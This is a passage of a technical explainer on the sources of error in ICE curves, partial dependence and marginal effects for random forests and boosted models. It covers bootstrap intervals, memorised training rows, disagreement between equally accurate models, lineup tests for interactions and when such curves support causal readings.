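A tree ensemble's individual conditional expectation curves and averaged marginal effects are estimates of relationships in the population. They can be wrong because the model misses part of the true relationship, because the model depends on the particular training sample, or because the analyst averaged over too few rows. Even a curve that describes the population accurately may not predict what would happen if someone changed the feature.

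### Four sources of error

Partial dependence has a natural target in the population, which is the curve we would get by averaging the true expected outcomes instead of the model's predictions. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the expected squared error of an estimated curve into four parts:

error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

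| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Model bias | The model differs from the truth in the same direction each time the analyst trains it on a new sample |
| Estimation bias | The rows used for averaging give a systematically wrong curve for the fitted model |
| Model variance | A new training sample gives a different model |
| Estimation variance | New rows for averaging give a different curve for the same model |

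Partial dependence has no estimation bias if the rows used for averaging were not used in training. Accumulated local effects can still have estimation bias in that case, because the method divides the feature's range into intervals.

The variance of a partial dependence estimate at a given value is the variance of the ICE curves there, divided by the number of rows. If the analyst first subtracts each curve's mean, only interactions contribute to this variance. In the two-tree forest, the two kinds of centered curve lie 0.15 above and below their average, so an average over 100 rows has a standard error of 0.15 / √100 = 0.015. For a feature without interactions, the error after centering is zero for any number of rows. Accumulated local effects need more rows because each step of the curve averages only the rows in one interval.

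To measure the four parts, Heiß and colleagues simulated three regression problems with known formulas. They fitted additive models and XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, to 1,250 or 10,000 observations. Each model had a tuned version and one with settings chosen to overfit, and they ran every combination 30 times. They computed the curves on the training rows, on a validation set containing 20% of the rows, and by five-fold cross-validation, which averages five curves, each computed on a different fifth of the data using a model trained on the other four.

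Heiß and colleagues found that computing these curves on the training rows added negligible bias, even for overfitted models. For one feature and 10,000 observations, the tuned XGBoost model's partial dependence had a bias of 0.414 on the training rows and 0.420 on the validation rows. The validation curves generally had a larger total error, because holding back a fifth of the data leaves less for training and far fewer rows for averaging. Cross-validation usually gave the lowest variance and helped overfitted models most. Heiß and colleagues conclude that using the training data is safe and often preferable.

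Correlation between features mattered much more than the choice of rows. In one simulation the true function was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, and x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. The table compares the average squared errors of the tuned XGBoost model's curves for x₁, computed on validation rows. The table's last two rows come from a simulation with a different formula and independent features, so they are useful only for comparing the two methods.

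| Features | Observations | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.9 | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Independent | 1,250 | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Independent | 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

With correlated features, nearly all of the error in partial dependence is bias. At 1,250 observations the bias was 0.54, and its square accounts for 0.29 of the mean squared error of 0.30. Eight times as much data reduced the error by only 40%, compared with 89% for accumulated local effects, as we would expect if the bias comes from averaging over combinations of feature values that the data don't contain. With independent features, partial dependence has a smaller error than accumulated local effects because it uses every row at every grid value.

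The two methods have different targets when features are correlated, and each error in the table measures how far an estimate is from its own method's target. In the correlated simulation, the true partial dependence of x₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1. The true accumulated local effect is x₁ + 0.45x₁² plus a constant, and the squared term comes from the interaction between correlated features, as in Apley's example. Even an accurate estimate of the accumulated local effect therefore doesn't recover the partial dependence.

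Tuning a model for prediction does not always give the best curve. In the same simulation, the bias for x₁ was 0.32 for the overfitted XGBoost model and 0.54 for the tuned one. The overfitted model had more variance, but its total error for x₁ was smaller.

Heiß and colleagues studied averages for numerical outcomes in problems with few features. They did not study random forests or individual curves. Both omissions matter because a random forest can reproduce its training labels in a way that hardly affects the average curve but distorts the individual ones.

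### Memorised training rows

Many forests grow each tree until every leaf contains a single class. The bootstrap sample for a tree misses a given row with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.37, so about 63% of the trees train on that row. If no other row has the same feature values, each of these trees puts the row in a pure leaf and returns its own label. The forest's prediction for a training row is therefore about

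p = 0.63 · y + 0.37 · q

where y is the row's label (one or zero) and q is the average prediction of the trees that did not train on it.

Suppose 30% of the patients have a disease, blood pressure has no influence on it, and q is 0.3 for everyone. The table covers the case where, in every tree, a step in blood pressure moves each patient out of the leaf that contains their own record.

| | Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Average over all patients |
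|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the observed value | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Prediction after the step | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Forward marginal effect | −0.44 | +0.19 | 0 |

The ICE curve of a patient with the disease peaks at the patient's own blood pressure, and the curve of a patient without it dips there. Trees that don't split on blood pressure near the patient's value leave the patient in the same leaf, so real distortions are smaller. If the step moves patients out of their own leaves in only half of the trees that trained on them, the effects are −0.22 and +0.09.

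The average marginal effect is correctly zero in both cases. In general, the distortion of the average is at most 0.63 times the difference between the mean of q and the observed disease rate. The distortion is small when the trees that did not train on a row predict the right rate overall. In a subgroup where half the patients have the disease but q averages 0.4, it could reach −0.06. Partial dependence is even less sensitive, because at any grid value only the few rows observed near that value can be in their own leaves.

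Measures of heterogeneity are not protected in this way. In the table, the forward effects have a standard deviation of 0.29, although the true effect is zero for everyone. An analyst who searches for subgroups with similar effects would be fitting rules to noise. The grid can also hide the problem, because if it skips a patient's own value, the curve may miss the peak. The patient's mark then lies well above the line.

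Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, mapped a forest's predictions and found "spikes of probability" around individual training cases. One of their forests classified ovarian tumours into five types, from benign to metastatic. Its score was how often it identified the patient with a given type among five patients, one of each type, so guessing would score 0.2. The forest scored 0.97 on the 5,900 training patients and 0.56 on the other 2,498. Logistic regression scored 0.52 on both.

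Barreñada and colleagues consider the spikes around isolated cases mostly harmless for prediction, because a new patient is unlikely to have exactly the same values. This reasoning does not apply to ICE plots of the training data, because every curve in them passes through the exact values of a training case.

There are three ways to avoid the problem:

- Hold back some rows and draw the curves for those. No tree has trained on them, so no curve has a peak at its own value. The curves still cross other rows' spikes, which makes them jagged.
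- Draw out-of-bag curves. For each row, average only the trees that did not train on it. This needs no separate test set, but in a forest of 500 trees each curve uses only about 184 of them, so it is noisier. Different rows also use different trees, so two curves can differ for that reason alone.
- Grow shallower trees. If a leaf contains 20 rows, each label counts for about a twentieth of the leaf's value, and the peak in the example shrinks from 0.44 to a few hundredths.

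In *Storms prediction* (2008), a comparison of random forests with logistic regression, the whole forest ranked its own training rows almost perfectly, but the out-of-bag predictions were much worse. However, Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that out-of-bag error can slightly overestimate the true error, especially when the classes are balanced and there are few observations and many features.

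An out-of-bag curve uses only some of the forest's trees, but the whole forest will make the decisions. A bank that wants to know what its forest will return for a customer in the training data should therefore use the whole forest's curve, including its spikes. Held-out or out-of-bag curves are better for learning about the population.

Shallower trees also give better probabilities. Barreñada and colleagues simulated 192 scenarios and found that forests with a minimum node size of 20 generally ranked new cases better than forests with a minimum of 2. When they tuned the minimum on their three medical datasets, the best values were 8, 261 and 591 rows, or 0.1%, 2.1% and 3.9% of the training data. They advise against fully grown trees when the aim is to estimate probabilities.

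### Intervals that include the training

Software usually reports a forest's marginal effects without standard errors. Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, obtain them by repeating the whole analysis:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the rows.
2. Train the model again on this sample.
3. Compute the partial dependence at every grid value.
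4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the curves at each grid value as a confidence band.

The same bootstrap procedure gives an interval for an average marginal effect, provided the step size is the same in every round. Cook and colleagues checked the method on a linear regression, where the right answer is known. For the effect of living area on the logarithm of the house price, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.00000945 and the bootstrap gave 0.00000928.

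Retraining the model takes the most computation, but skipping it makes the interval too narrow. In the correlated simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the partial dependence of x₁ had a variance of 0.0123 on validation rows, of which 0.0119 came from the model. An analyst who kept the XGBoost model fixed and resampled only the validation rows would get an interval less than a fifth as wide as it should be.

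Cook and colleagues applied the method to 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. They planned to report the slopes of the partial dependence curves, but the slopes were volatile for the random forest and the boosted model, so they recommend reading the curves themselves for tree models. Both models predicted that price falls steeply over a house's first 35 years. After that the fall was modest and, judging by the confidence band, often indistinguishable from zero.

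An outer bootstrap causes two problems specific to random forests. The forest already draws a bootstrap sample for each tree, so each tree in a refitted forest is trained on only about 47% of the distinct original rows instead of 63%, and the refitted forests learn from less information than the original. Out-of-bag curves are also no longer valid, because the outer sample contains copies of some rows, and a tree may have trained on one copy while the software treats another as unseen. Computing the curves on held-out rows avoids this second problem.

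A bootstrap band measures variance but not bias. In the same simulation, the curve's standard deviation was 0.11, so a 95% band would extend about 0.22 on each side. The typical bias was 0.54. Such a band would miss the true curve over much of the range, and the problem would get worse as the dataset grew, because the variance shrinks faster than the bias.

### Correcting the bias of a smoothed forest

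Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning*, directly estimate a population quantity, the average slope of the true expected outcome (for a classifier, the true probability) with respect to a continuous feature x. Because a forest's own slopes are zero almost everywhere, they first smooth the fitted forest and then correct the result.

The smoothing replaces each prediction with an average of the forest's predictions at nearby values of x, weighted by a normal curve with standard deviation h. A jump of size J at threshold t then contributes (J/h) · φ((x − t)/h) to the slope at x, where φ is the standard normal density. In the two-tree forest, the prediction for an instance with z = 0 jumps by 0.2 at x = 3 and by 0.3 at x = 5. With h = 1, its slope at x = 4 is (0.2 + 0.3) · 0.242 = 0.12.

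The average of these slopes is still biased, because smoothing and the forest's own errors both distort it. The correction uses the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the smoothed predictions:

estimate = (1/n) · Σᵢ [slopeᵢ + wᵢ · (yᵢ − f̃(xᵢ, zᵢ))]

Here f̃ is the smoothed forest. The weight wᵢ depends on how unusual the instance's x is, given its other features. If x is normally distributed around an expected value m(z) with standard deviation σ(z), the weight is

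wᵢ = (xᵢ − m(zᵢ)) / σ(zᵢ)²

For example, suppose patients with a given age and body weight have an average blood pressure of 130, with a standard deviation of 10. A patient with a blood pressure of 140 then gets a weight of (140 − 130)/10² = 0.1. If the smoothed forest predicts 0.3 for such patients, each patient with the disease contributes 0.1 · 0.7 = +0.07 and each patient without it contributes 0.1 · (−0.3) = −0.03. If 30% of them have the disease, the contributions average zero and the slope stays the same. If 40% do, the contributions average +0.01, because the forest has underestimated the risk at high blood pressure.

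The analyst can estimate m and σ with any machine learning method. Klyne and Shah assume that x differs from one kind of patient to another only in its mean and spread, which reduces a difficult estimation problem to familiar ones. The estimate is an average of one term per row, so the standard deviation of the terms divided by √n gives a standard error, and from that a confidence interval. In Klyne and Shah's simulations, these intervals compared well with those from existing methods over a range of settings, including some that violated the assumptions. The R package `drape` implements the method.

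The residuals have to come from rows that the forest did not train on. For a training row of a fully grown forest, the residual is 0.37 · (y − q), so the correction would shrink by almost two thirds.

The result describes the population's average slope, not the forest. The method works only for continuous features, and because it reduces a relationship to one number, opposite slopes still cancel. Klyne and Shah also point out that any test for a non-zero average slope with a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible relationship detects real effects no more than 5% of the time. Any useful interval therefore depends on assumptions about how smooth or simple the relationship is.

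### Equally accurate models that disagree

A bootstrap shows how much the results vary for one algorithm. A different algorithm may reach the same accuracy but produce different curves. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example with four models. They simulated 1,000 observations of y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise. A third feature, x₃, had no influence on y, but each pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. On a separate test set, all four models had an R² of 0.729 and a typical error of 0.354. Their partial dependence curves differed:

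| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Straight rise | Less than a third as strong as x₁ | Slight fall, not significant |
| Decision tree | Rise, then flat at both ends | No effect | No effect |
| Random forest | Rise | Half as strong as x₁ | Half as strong as x₁ |
| Neural network | Rise | As strong as x₁ | Changes direction |

The forest gives x₃ a clear positive effect because each split is limited to a random subset of features, and x₃ is a good substitute for x₁ when x₁ is not available. The decision tree makes the opposite error and ignores x₂, because x₁ carries most of the same information.

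Biecek and colleagues also drew 95% bootstrap bands around the curves. The bands of different models hardly overlapped, so most of them must miss the true curve. The researchers chose the formula, the settings and the random seeds to make the models' accuracy match, so the example proves that such disagreement can happen but not that it is common.

Cook and colleagues' house price models differ in a similar way on real data. The support vector machine and the boosted model had nearly equal cross-validated R² (0.839 and 0.842). Measured by SHAP-style contributions, age accounted for 5% to 10% of the support vector machine's output and up to 50% of the boosted model's. They suggest that when several flexible methods fit different shapes, there may not be enough data to tell which is right.

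Analysts who want to learn about the population should compute the same effect from several models with similar accuracy and report the range. If the effect is positive in a forest, a boosted model and a regression with curved terms, that is better evidence of its sign than a narrow interval from any one of them. Agreement between a forest and a boosted model alone is weaker evidence, because both are made of trees and can share a bias when features are correlated.

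### Testing whether an interaction is real

Flexible models find some interactions in pure noise, so ICE curves that are not parallel don't prove that the features interact in the population. Goldstein and colleagues adapted a visual test to this problem, in which a viewer has to pick the real plot out of a lineup of fakes:

1. Fit a model of the form g(x) + h(z), in which the feature x does not interact with the others, and compute its residuals.
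2. Shuffle the residuals, or only their signs, and add them back to the fitted values. The new outcomes have realistic noise but no interaction between x and z.
3. Train the original algorithm on the new outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are 19 such plots.
5. Put the real plot at a random position among them and ask the viewer which one looks different.

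If there is no real interaction, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5% level. The 1% level would take 100 plots. The null plots come from the same algorithm and the same rows, so they contain the same kinds of artefact as the real one, including memorised rows and jagged curves.

Goldstein and colleagues applied the test to the depression trial, in which BART predicted the same average result for cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine but different results for individual patients. There was good reason to doubt these individual differences, because the model had 37 patient characteristics and only 156 patients. The original analysis, which used a linear model, had found no significant difference between the two treatments. The real plot was clearly identifiable in the lineup of 20, so Goldstein and colleagues rejected the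 hypothesis that the treatment has the same effect for everyone.

The evidence was weaker for the neural network that rated white wines. The real plot for pH was among the two most extreme in the lineup, but a viewer could easily have chosen the other one. The curves in the real plot looked very different for wines with high and low alcohol content, so even an impressive ICE plot can resemble one that the algorithm produces when there is no interaction.

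A correct choice shows that x interacts with some other feature but doesn't identify which one. In the trial, the lineup supports an interaction between treatment and patient characteristics in general, but the role of marital status remains a guess based on the colours of the curves. Someone who has already seen the real plot is a poor judge, so it is better to ask a colleague who hasn't, or to compute a number, such as the spread of the centred curves, for the real model and for each of the 19 others.

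The procedure assumes a numerical outcome, so for a classifier, shuffled residuals would not give labels of zero and one. An analyst can instead fit a model that is additive in log-odds, draw new labels at random from its probabilities, and train the ensemble on those labels. The plots should then also be in log-odds.

### When a curve describes a cause

Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the observation that partial dependence has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard method for estimating causal effects from observational data. With the true expected outcomes in place of the model's predictions, the formula is:

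average outcome if everyone had x = v: Σ_z P(z) · E[Y | x = v, z]

A small example shows what the adjustment does. Half the patients in a hospital are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and the drug lowers every patient's risk of death by 0.1.

| | With the drug | Without the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
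| Mild cases | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Partial dependence, severity in the model | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Partial dependence, severity missing | 0.42 | 0.28 | +0.14 |

A model fitted without severity can only compare patients who received the drug with those who did not. Because most patients on the drug are severe cases, the drug appears to increase the risk. Both this model and the one that includes severity are well calibrated, and nothing in this model's ICE plot would reveal the error.

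Zhao and Hastie name three requirements for reading such a curve causally: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram, and suitable plots, such as partial dependence and ICE plots. The diagram shows which features influence which others, and the analyst uses it to check that the model includes every common cause of the feature and the outcome, or at least enough features to block their influence.

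The model must also not include features that are consequences of the feature of interest. Suppose an extra hour of exercise per week lowers a person's risk of heart disease by 0.02 directly and by another 0.01 through a one-kilogram weight loss. If the model includes weight, an ICE curve for exercise holds weight constant and shows a reduction of 0.02, but a doctor would see a reduction of 0.03 in practice. To get that figure, the analyst has to leave weight out of the model or let it change along with exercise when computing the predictions. *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, an online chapter from a statistics group at LMU Munich, simulates systems with known causes and describes cases in which partial dependence does and does not match the effect of an intervention.

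A further condition is that every kind of patient must occur at each value of the feature. If doctors gave the drug to all severe cases, the data would contain no untreated severe patients, and the model's prediction for them would be an extrapolation. For a continuous feature, this condition is easier to meet for small changes. Klyne and Shah note that, if there is no unmeasured confounding, their average slope describes how the average outcome would change if everyone's value of the feature shifted by a very small amount.

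In observational data, the analyst cannot verify that the model includes every common cause. This check is unnecessary when treatment is assigned at random, because the treatment is then independent of the patients' characteristics, measured or not. The depression trial was randomized, so changing a patient's treatment in the model estimates how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Each kind of patient could have received either treatment, so the data also support these predictions better than they support predictions for most altered instances.

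Randomisation supports a causal interpretation only for the treatment. If the interaction with marital status is real, a doctor could use it when choosing between the two treatments. But marriage may not cause the difference in treatment effect, because nobody assigned marital status at random, and married patients may also differ in age, income or medical history. An ICE curve for marital status from the same model would look just like the curve for treatment but describe only an association.
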